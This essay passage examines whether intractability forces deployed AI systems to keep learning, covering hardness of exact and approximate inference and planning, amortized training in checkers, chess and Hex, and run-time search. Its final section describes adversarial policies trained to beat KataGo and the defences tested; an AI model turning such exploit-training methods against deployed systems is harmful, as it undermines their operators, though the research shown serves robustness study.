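P versus NP is still open, but on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Each proof shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To get the permanent, you take every way of picking one number from each row and column, multiply the numbers in each pick, and add up the products. Exact inference also involves huge sums of products, but a computer program can do more with numbers than add and multiply them, so the result doesn't settle whether a fast program for inference exists.

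Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 after the new proofs. Even a proof that P = NP might not help a planner, because, as Basu and Sabin note, it wouldn't necessarily provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

None of the results in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October leaves them standing. It does affect how quickly the difficulty has to grow. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows no faster than in proportion to

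$$n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for a formula with n variables and conditions of any fixed length. That is still nearly proportional to n, because the factor that multiplies n shrinks extremely slowly. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose translation into a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables. The post also warns that a result which assumed the hypothesis may still be true, although it now needs another proof.

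The refutation does affect exact inference in one respect, because Anthropic's algorithm also counts solutions. It can therefore answer the query about the final node, for any formula of this kind, in less than the exponential time that the hypothesis required. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core with no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that a simpler refutation appeared within a month. But at any size a computer can store, OpenAI's version is still the exhaustive search that Szeider described, so no plant robot has become faster.

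Earlier in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other long-standing hypotheses, both about problems already in P. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, for which the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, for which the textbook method takes about n³ steps. APSP is planning in a deterministic world whose states are all listed. Theorists had assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent. The paper lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm that Claude discovered.

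All else being equal, the smaller 3SUM exponent would save less than 2 per cent of the steps for a billion numbers, but the new algorithms have enormous hidden constants and may be impractical in their current form. They matter here mainly as a warning about evidence. Theorists believed these hypotheses largely because decades of effort had failed to beat the textbook methods, and had used the hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that a reduction is an algorithm, so the reductions theorists built as evidence of hardness now give faster algorithms for many other problems.

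The belief that P ≠ NP also rests partly on failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, so it deserves slightly less confidence than it did a year ago. But the refutations only lowered an exponent in a running time or made an exponential running time grow more slowly. None showed that an NP-complete problem is in P, which would be needed to undermine the NP-hardness results behind step 1.

### What the theorems leave open

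These theorems concern the worst case, but the robot's owner has one ring with one set of probabilities, so none of them shows that the plant is hard to run.

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how computation grows with problem size, so they don't apply to a plant that always has 40 components. If those components are identical, rotating the ring gives an equivalent problem, which reduces the 1.1 trillion states to about 27 billion distinct ones. A large server can store a value for each. Even with this symmetry, though, a ring of 100 identical components has more than 10²⁸ distinct states. Similarly, J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers generalized to boards of any size is EXP-complete, but Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved the ordinary eight-by-eight game in 2007.

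Suppose the robot needs the probability that component 7 is off at a single moment, and each component's condition is directly linked only to those of its two neighbours. The program can then remove the other components from the sum one at a time. Each removal involves three components, or eight combinations, so the calculation covers about 300 combinations instead of 1.1 trillion. A network's treewidth is one less than the largest number of components this method must consider together when it removes them in the best order. A ring has a treewidth of 2, however long it is. For networks like this one, the running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of components.

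This advantage can be lost over time, because the effect of a failure can spread one place around the ring each hour. After forty hours it may have reached every component, and a program that updates its beliefs exactly from the whole record of alarms may then need a probability for each of the 2⁴⁰ states. So a simple description of what happens in one hour doesn't guarantee an easy calculation over a month. Simple structure doesn't always make planning easy either, since deterministic planning is still PSPACE-complete when the influences among the variables never form a loop.

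In 2010, Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that low treewidth is also necessary for fast exact inference on all networks with a given structure. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer establishes this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true.

Bylander notes that NP-complete problems appear to be hard only in narrow ranges. In the best-known example, random 3-SAT, almost any formula with few conditions per variable has many solutions, and when there are very many conditions, a program soon finds a contradiction. The hardest formulas have around 4.3 conditions per variable. Bylander also cites his own result that, under certain assumptions about how planning problems arise, an efficient method solves most of them. Real plants aren't random formulas, so the owner can't get a figure from these results, but they do show that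 a PSPACE-complete problem can be easy most of the time.

Some problems are hard because people designed them to be. Working out a secret key from an encrypted message is an inference problem, and according to Basu and Sabin, much of modern encryption relies on such problems being extraordinarily hard. Almost every case has to be hard, because if only the worst cases were, an attacker could break most messages. This is the best evidence that an advanced AI will meet intractable problems in practice, but it has been weaker since 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

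An AI that comes across an encrypted message doesn't usually need to read it, just as the robot doesn't usually need the best possible repair order. Step 1 is therefore true of exact planning and exact inference in general, and of some particular tasks such as breaking a good cipher. For most of what an AI system does, nobody has shown how often the hard cases arise. Bylander instead concluded from intractability that exact solutions to such problems can't be what makes a creature intelligent, because no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations.

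## Whether approximate answers escape the hardness

Step 2 of the argument is only the claim that no system is optimal at deployment. Suboptimal repair policies include both those that earn 99.9 per cent of the possible maximum and those that fail disastrously. The argument therefore matters in practice only if good answers, and not just perfect ones, are hard to compute. Theorists have proved that they often are, but the results depend heavily on what counts as good.

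### What "approximately right" can mean

Suppose a tank overflows whenever components 7 and 8 are both off, and the robot is estimating the probability p of this. An estimate has an absolute error of at most ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε. It has a relative error of at most ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). If p is 0.0001, an estimate of zero is well within an absolute error of 0.01, but a relative error of at most 1 requires an estimate between 0.00005 and 0.0002. The absolute standard is fine for a robot choosing which component to look at next, but useless to a safety engineer who wants to know how often the tank will overflow.

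A randomized method may guarantee only that its answer is within the stated error with a stated probability, such as 0.9. This matters little, because the robot can raise that probability by repeating the calculation and taking the median. Three independent runs raise it to at least 0.972, and more runs can bring it as close to 1 as needed.

For planning, the usual standard is a near-optimal policy, whose expected long-run reward is within ε of the optimal value V*(s) from every state s. Such a policy can repair 7 and 8 in the wrong order every time if the order hardly affects earnings. It can also allow an occasional overflow, unless the reward function penalizes overflows so heavily that the expected loss exceeds ε.

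### Estimating a probability

Approximation escapes the hardness when the robot has no alarms to take into account. Calculating the exact probability that 7 and 8 are both off is #P-hard, but the robot can estimate it by simulating the plant many times and counting how often this happens. By a standard inequality, 50,000 runs give an absolute error of at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.95, whether the plant has 40 components or 40,000, and however they are connected. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the method to a 1986 paper by Max Henrion.

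Nothing similar works for relative error. In the valve network, an estimate of the final node's probability with any finite relative error would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so computing one would solve satisfiability.

Even estimating a probability to within a fixed absolute error becomes hard once some variables have been observed. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that this is NP-hard for every error below ½. A program that always answers "½" is never wrong by more than ½, so guaranteeing any smaller error is already intractable. The result holds even when there is only one observation and no node has more than three arrows into it.

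To see why in the valve example, suppose a program is accurate to within 0.49 and the robot gives it the input that the final node is on, meaning that all three conditions hold.

1. The robot asks for the probability that valve A is open. One solution has A open and the other has it shut, so the true answer is 0.5 and the program may return almost anything. Say it returns 0.8. The true probability is then at least 0.31, so some solution has A open, and the robot fixes A open.
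2. It asks about B. The remaining solution has B shut, so the program returns at most 0.49, and the robot fixes B shut.
3. It asks about C. The true probability is 1, so the program returns at least 0.51, and the robot fixes C open.
4. It checks the result, which satisfies all three conditions.

With 100 valves, 100 very rough answers would find a solution if one existed, and if none did, the final check would fail. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that allowing answers that are only probably correct doesn't help either, under assumptions most theorists accept.

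Simulation has the same problem. To take the alarms into account, the robot has to discard every run in which the simulated alarms differ from the real ones. If tonight's pattern occurs one night in a thousand, the robot needs about 50 million runs instead of 50,000. If an alarm is equally likely to sound or stay silent each hour, the probability of any particular forty-hour record is one in 1.1 trillion.

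Simpler formulas don't always avoid the hardness. If every condition only requires valves to be open, opening all of them is a solution. But Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the solutions is intractable even for formulas like this. For most of the restricted kinds of formula in the paper, approximating the count is also intractable, though Roth found some classes where counting is easy. A robot may therefore be able to find a plan that works but not estimate how many other plans would work.

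One way out is to rely on SAT solvers, which have improved enormously over the past three decades. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that most of the approximations in use with guaranteed error bounds are no easier than exact inference in the worst case. The exception is an answer that is probably correct to within a relative error, which a program can compute efficiently if it can call a fast SAT solver. Unless P = NP, no solver is fast on every formula, but existing solvers are fast on many formulas that arise in practice.

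Noise in the network is the other way to escape the hardness. The valve network depends on lamps that follow their inputs with certainty. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that a randomized algorithm can achieve a small relative error when a network has no such extreme probabilities. The relevant ratio is the highest probability that a node's table gives for an outcome, divided by the lowest it gives for the same outcome. In Guestrin and colleagues' network, the chance that a machine nobody reboots will be working at the next step ranges from below 0.05 to 0.95, so the ratio is above 19. If failed machines never recovered by themselves, the lower figure would be zero and the ratio infinite.

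Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy", but the algorithm's guarantee also requires the number of observations to be small. Kwisthout notes that without that limit, the problem is NP-hard again for any ratio above 1. This makes sense because many unreliable alarms can together be almost as conclusive as one perfect alarm.

### Finding an explanation

The case against approximation as a general remedy comes from cognitive science. Many cognitive scientists model the mind as doing Bayesian inference. When critics object that this is intractable, these scientists often reply that the mind only approximates it. In a 2011 letter to the editor, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij called such claims mathematically unfounded and often provably unjustified.

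Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some evidence. For the robot, this explanation is a complete list of which components are on and which are off, given the alarms. Finding the most probable list is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum. It is even NP-hard to find a list with probability at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. Fast algorithms for these problems do well only on some inputs, such as networks with low treewidth. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that this version of the problem remains hard even when extreme probabilities are banned.

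The robot can do with less than a complete explanation, though, because it only needs to know which component to repair next. Suppose that, given the alarms, each of 40 components is working with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The most probable complete explanation is that all 40 work, which has a 13 per cent chance of being right and is little help in choosing a repair. A theorem about complete explanations doesn't establish that choosing the next repair is hard.

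*Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Kwisthout and van Rooij, distinguishes three meanings of "approximate". An approximate explanation can be almost as probable as the best one, resemble the best one, or be likely to be the best one. None of these implies the others. If "7 and 8 failed" has probability 0.20 and "23 failed" has 0.19, the second explanation is nearly as probable but sends the robot to the wrong end of the plant.

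Even under a single definition, NP-hard problems differ in how well they can be approximated. The knapsack problem can be framed as choosing which items to load into a van with limited room. Finding the best load is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of it. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation of the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook unless P = NP.

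### Finding a good policy

Planning problems vary just as much. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, so unless P = PSPACE, no efficient planner can guarantee a plan even within a million times the length of the shortest. In the blocks world, by contrast, unstacking and rebuilding gives a plan at most twice as long as the shortest, provided the planner leaves alone every block already in its final place on the right blocks. This method moves each of the other blocks at most twice, and any plan has to move each of them at least once.

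For worlds with chance in them, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a method whose cost doesn't depend on the number of states. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. Before each decision, the robot does the following:

1. From the present state, it runs the simulator C times for each of its k actions.
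2. It does the same from every state that turns up, and so on, until it has looked H steps ahead.
3. It gives the states at the bottom of this tree a value of zero.
4. Working upwards, it values each action at its reward plus γ times the average value of the C sampled outcomes, and each state at the value of its best action.
5. It takes the action with the highest value at the top.

The tree covers a tiny fraction of the possible futures. That is enough for the same reason that an opinion poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. The cost of a decision is proportional to (kC)ᴴ, where

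$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad H = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{\max}} \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H \log\frac{kHV_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \log\frac{R_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest total reward the robot could receive. Suppose the robot has two actions, a largest reward of 1, an allowed loss ε of 0.1, and a discount factor of 0.5, so that each hour's reward counts half as much as the previous hour's. Then λ is 0.00625, H is 9, and C is about 27 million. The computation then takes roughly 54 million to the ninth power, or 4 × 10⁶⁹, operations.

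Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner with nothing but a simulator must sometimes make on the order of 2ʰ calls to it, where h = log ε / log γ. They imagine a branching tree of choices in which a single leaf, picked at random, carries the only reward. A planner that can't see the tree from outside has to search for that leaf. For the same two-action robot, the two results compare like this:

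| Discount factor γ | Steps ahead, H | Upper bound on the method's cost | Calls that any such planner sometimes needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 × 10⁶⁹ | about 10 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 10¹³³⁷ | about 4 million |
| 0.99 | 1,742 | 10³⁶⁰²⁹ | about 10⁶⁹ |

A maintenance robot has to take next week into account, so the bottom row is the realistic case. The method's guarantee is worthless there, because a lookup table with an entry for each of the plant's 1.1 trillion states would need far less computation. But the theorems sometimes establish very little. In the top row, they show only that a decision takes between ten and 4 × 10⁶⁹ steps.

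Extra structure quickly reduces the computation needed. If each action has only one possible outcome, sampling it more than once is pointless, and the nine-step tree has only 512 branches at the bottom. If the robot can reach only a few thousand states from its current one, the tree never needs to be wider than that. The robot can also look less far ahead if it replaces the zeros at the bottom with good estimates of those states' values.

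For a robot that only hears alarms, Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, looked for a near-best strategy within a restricted class, such as strategies with limited memory, rather than among all strategies. If the class isn't too complex, the work required again doesn't depend on the number of states. But the best strategy in the class may be a poor one.

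None of these methods requires the robot to learn during deployment. With enough computing power, a frozen robot that built a new tree before every repair and then discarded it would be near-optimal throughout.

### Whether approximation is a cure

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij hold that approximation is tractable only where some added structure makes it so. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, cognitive scientists who defend Bayesian models of the mind, think the worry about intractability is misplaced. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) quotes their reply that people "simply have to use successful algorithms". A person can behave sensibly without calculating the best behaviour, just as a bird can fly without solving the equations of aerodynamics.

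van Rooij and colleagues answer that the bird doesn't help. If behaviour really matched an intractable function in every situation, some physical process would have to be producing the right outputs in time. No known process can do that for an NP-hard function, and claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins manage it have not held up. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, raises a related doubt about what it even means for the mind to approximate one calculation by carrying out another.

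Both sides accept that people cope well with real tasks, and the structure that makes a task tractable can be quite modest. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows faster than polynomially only with a particular feature of the input, such as treewidth. With 1,000 variables and a feature of size 10, a running time of 2¹⁰ × 1,000 is about a million steps. If the feature were instead an exponent on the number of variables, the running time would be 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰ steps. Kwisthout and van Rooij themselves describe approximation as "neither panacea nor placebo", and it does widen the choice of helpful features. Exact inference on large networks generally relies on low treewidth, whereas simulation works at any treewidth if the evidence isn't too improbable.

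Chater and Oaksford's reply is more convincing for a deployed machine than for a theory of the mind. A theory of which function the mind computes has to hold wherever people think well, but the plant's owner only needs adequate repairs in the situations that come up. The complexity theorists are still right that calling a method "approximate" is no evidence that its repairs will be adequate.

### Settling it for a particular task

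Kwisthout and van Rooij list what anyone should provide who claims that approximation makes a task tractable:

- an exact definition of the approximation;
- if that is still NP-hard, the features of the problem that are supposed to be small in real situations;
- a proof that the task is tractable when they are small;
- evidence that they really are small.

The last item is usually the weak one. In their worked example, they argue that human belief networks probably have low treewidth, because low treewidth helps prevent overfitting when a program learns a network from data, and people seem to avoid overfitting too. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A plant's owner can do better than guess by using the wiring diagram and a year of alarm records to work out the treewidth and how improbable the alarms usually are.

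The definition of an acceptable approximation should depend on how much harm an error could do. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast diagnosing a serious disease, where a large error could lead to a dangerous treatment, with a fingerprint lock that occasionally turns away an authorized person. They also suggest a standard for systems that act when a probability crosses a threshold. For example, the robot might have to shut the plant down if the risk is above 3 per cent and keep it running if the risk is below 2 per cent, with either choice acceptable in between. Meeting this standard is feasible with a good SAT solver, as is computing the probably correct relative estimate.

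Some methods work well without a proof behind them, so testing matters too. Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan tested an approximation on a large set of diagnostic cases, using a medical network in which exact inference is feasible for only a few of them. Testers can compare an approximation with the exact answer only where that answer is available, and those cases may be easier.

The owner can often bound how far a policy falls short of the best one without knowing what the best one is. If a frozen robot keeps 97 per cent of the components working, no other policy can beat it by more than three percentage points, because none can exceed 100. An easier version of the problem gives a tighter bound. A robot that sees every component can do at least as well as one that only hears alarms, so no alarm-driven policy can beat the best score with full sight. If the frozen robot is already close to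 that score, continued learning can add almost nothing while the plant stays the same.

Step 2 is therefore true in a limited sense. Unless P = NP, every efficient general-purpose planner falls short of the optimum in some cases, but the theorems don't fix the size of the shortfall. It could be a fraction of a per cent at the plant, but total for a robot trying to open a safe with a long code, because a code with one wrong digit doesn't open the safe.

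## Paying for planning during training

A robot that builds a search tree before every repair and then discards it has to plan from scratch every hour. Its designers could do most of this computation before release. They would run a slow planner on many sample states of the plant, record the repair it selects in each, and train a neural network to output the same repair from the same state. The trained network would take only milliseconds to run. Computer scientists call this amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading the cost of a purchase over the years of its use.

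Amortization could undermine the argument from intractability because it moves the heavy computation that planning requires into training. If the network's repairs are good enough, the robot doesn't need to keep learning after deployment.

### Direct and amortized optimization

In direct optimization, a system works out what to do about the situation x when that situation arises:

$$a_{\text{direct}}(x) = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(x, a)$$

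Here Q̂(x, a) is the value that a search calculates, on the spot, for taking action a in x. In amortized optimization, the calculation happens during training, and what it optimizes is the weights φ of a network f:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L\big(f_\phi(x),\, a_{\text{direct}}(x)\big)\big], \qquad a_{\text{amortized}}(x) = f_{\phi^*}(x)$$

L is a penalty for disagreeing with the planner, and D is the range of situations in the training data. A situation outside D has no effect on the weights, so the network's answer there depends entirely on how well it generalizes from the situations in D.

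A direct planner needs only the rules or a simulator, and it improves with more time, but it may then also choose an action unlike anything it did in testing. An amortized system does not improve when run for longer, but it usually stays closer to its examples.

Most strong game programs combine a trained network with search. In AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network trains on the search's choices, which improves the next search. When training ends, the developers can freeze the network's weights and keep using the search. A plant robot built this way would use the network's estimates instead of zeros at the bottom of its search tree, so it could look ahead a few hours instead of 1,742.

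A system can also learn when thinking is worthwhile. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents learning to play 46 Atari games received a small penalty for every decision and could choose how long to repeat an action before deciding again. They made 3.4 times fewer decisions per second than a standard agent and scored higher on 75 per cent of the games. A robot could learn during training to search only when a failure looks strange, and keep that rule after its weights are frozen.

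### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs T in total, a search costs s per decision, and running the network costs r per decision. Amortization has paid for itself after this many decisions:

$$N^* = \frac{T}{s - r}$$

Suppose the plant's slow planner needs ten minutes on a server for each decision. The designers run it on a million sample states, which takes about 167,000 server-hours, and spend another 10,000 fitting the network. Running the network takes almost no computing time, so training it saves server time overall after about 1.06 million decisions. One robot that decides once an hour would need 121 years to make that many, so its owner should run the slow planner for each decision instead. A manufacturer with 500 such robots would reach that number in about three months.

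A slower planner hardly changes this result, because it increases both the computing time needed to produce the training examples and the time saved per decision. If each search took an hour, the break-even point would be 1.01 million decisions. As a rule of thumb, when the searches that produce the examples dominate the computing time for training, amortization saves time overall once the robots have made about as many decisions as there were examples.

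The rule leaves out speed. If a tank overflows five minutes after the alarm, a ten-minute search is too slow, however little computing it needs. The rule also holds only if the network's repairs are as good as the planner's and the plant stays the same. An owner who rebuilds half the ring may have to train the network again.

### Checkers, chess and Hex

Checkers is the clearest case of a finished system. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a computation that began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start through about 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the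 game. This produced a strategy that never loses, whoever the opponent is.

The team calls the game "weakly solved" because the proof covers only what can happen when the program follows its strategy from the start. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win. Behdin and colleagues' remark that learning can't improve a solved program's win rate is therefore slightly too strong. The program has nothing left to learn about avoiding defeat, but it could still learn which drawn positions tend to confuse people. The full proof would have filled many tens of terabytes, so the team stored only the top of the tree. The program recalculates the rest when it needs it, which takes about two minutes per search.

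Nobody can solve chess in this way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn. They took 10 million online games between people and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained transformers to predict these estimates, and the program then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead.

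The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about one in 75 of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so it can't have memorized them. It did less well in a tournament among programs. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 higher is expected to score about 91 per cent of the available points. They aren't comparable with ratings against people.

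| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 (50 ms per legal move) | – | 2711 |

So the transformer was 412 points behind the engine used to train it, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a bigger network would close the gap. The training data scored every forced win as 100 per cent, so in a won position the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the "searchless" program did occasionally rely on search.

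The chess experiment shows how much computation training can require. Stockfish's labelling took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor, enough time for it to choose about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each. The network would have to play at least that many moves to save as much computation as the labelling used. Because the network is slow to run, the true number is higher, or there may be no saving.

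*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the best measurements of the trade-off between training and search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board and which gets harder as the board gets larger. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and played them against one another. On the largest board, an agent with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. This held until the agent needed almost no search.

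If the same ratio held for the plant, which nobody has measured, the owner could use it to set the training budget. Suppose a robot took 1,000 server-hours to train and searches for ten minutes before each repair. Another 9,000 hours of training would cut the search to 40 seconds, and after about 58,000 repairs it would have saved as much server time as it used. One robot would take six and a half years to make that many repairs, and ten would take eight months.

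Amortization doesn't remove the exponential growth, however. The computation needed to train a perfect player rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. A single graphics card could train a perfect 9 × 9 player in under three hours. If the trend continued to 19 × 19, the same card would need roughly 97,000 years. Designers therefore can't achieve perfection on large problems by doing the computation during training, although they may not need perfection.

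These experiments no longer show what AI can do, but developers of language models routinely use the same method to train small models on long reasoning written by larger ones. The small model usually still reasons at length before it answers, so this training improves the search at least as much as it replaces it.

### Search with frozen weights

The chess ratings also show how much a frozen system gains from searching at run time. Leela Chess Zero's network has the same weights in both columns, and simulating 400 lines of play per move raised its rating by 440 points. Jones's snapshots also improved when given larger search trees. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses the Hex data, notes that every agent trained with 64-position trees, so the differences came entirely from search at run time. Jones was at first surprised that search could substitute for training so easily,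 and suggests this is because a search has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare for all of them.

Language models search in several ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists drawing several answers, deliberating for longer, exploring partial solutions and checking the results. Deliberation helps because each step the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can carry out a calculation far longer than one pass through its network allows. Repeated attempts help if something can recognize a right answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

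$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds one time in twenty would find the answer within fifty attempts 92 per cent of the time. Mathematics suits this method because a computer can check a formal proof quickly. The method fails on problems like the safe with a long code, where the chance of success on each attempt may be one in a trillion.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most impressive evidence for run-time search. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which fall into 372 families of results (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The same model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. The problems were open, so the model can't have been looking up stored answers. But OpenAI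 gave it about 4,000 problems, so most yielded no paper.

It is less certain that this system was frozen, because Constantin doesn't report whether the weights stayed the same across all the problems. The weights did change in February, when OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, but staff had prompted different versions of the model as training continued. The company later replaced this manual prompting with a simple automatic strategy, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*.

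One prompt followed by three hours of work is what you would expect from a frozen model that reasons at length, and nothing in the published description requires anything else. But some systems adjust their weights while working on a single problem, so the October results are strong evidence for run-time search and weaker evidence for frozen weights. The board games are less spectacular, but there the weights were clearly frozen.

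### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Ruoss and colleagues warn that opponents who played their chess program often enough might find weaknesses in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could also consult while planning its moves.

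Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. It had 0.13 per cent as much training as KataGo. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which captured large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo failed to protect. With less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, the second attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Both attackers play Go poorly and lose to amateurs.

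Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The program then never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which took 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one won up to 90 per cent of games against it. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation, won 81 per cent.
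- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old design was to blame. An attacker won 78 per cent of games.

Giving the defended program more search often helped. The table shows some of the results, which involve several different attackers. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
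|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Newer work on other games has found similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a varied population of opponents made programs for a two-player game harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained to beat them still won more than half its games against each one. *GARIP* (2026) tests frozen programs for Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex against freshly trained opponents. Its modified training method made programs harder to exploit in games where ordinary self-play cycles, with each new strategy beating the last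 but losing to an older one. It had no such advantage in other games, and in one comparison the ordinary program beat the modified one in 59 per cent of games.

### Too narrow a training range, or a need to keep learning

A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* offers two explanations for these failures. KataGo might have one or two faults that more training would remove, or it might have so many that someone can always train a new attacker to find another. The second explanation would support the argument from intractability, because a frozen program could then never be safe from an opponent that keeps learning.

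Tony Wang and colleagues observe that KataGo must have weak spots because optimal play in Go is intractable, but intractability doesn't explain this one. An amateur can see that the ring is in danger and knows how to save it, so the right move is easy to compute. KataGo missed it because it had learned by playing against copies of itself, which seldom if ever built such positions, so D, in the notation used earlier, contained few or none of them.

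Other findings suggest that the training was too narrow. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so the program trained against only a few. They think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, and a program trained on thousands of games with rings still missed the next version, though people need only one explanation. A wider range of examples may therefore not be enough unless networks also generalize better from them.

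None of this shows that the program has to change after release. A fixed policy can be unbeatable, as the checkers program is. Go must have such a policy too, because it is a finite game without chance or hidden information. That policy would take at least half the points over any pair of games in which the players swap colours. Nobody knows how to compute it, and the experiments confirm that present training methods fall far short of producing it.

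Updating the program didn't protect it either. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to its training. The May version still lost 56 per cent of games to another attacker, even with 65,536 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating faster, while an attacker is still practising against the program. This might work, since every attacker in these experiments could practise against an opponent that didn't change, but they didn't test it. Preventing attackers from playing thousands of games against a private copy would remove the same advantage without changing any weights.

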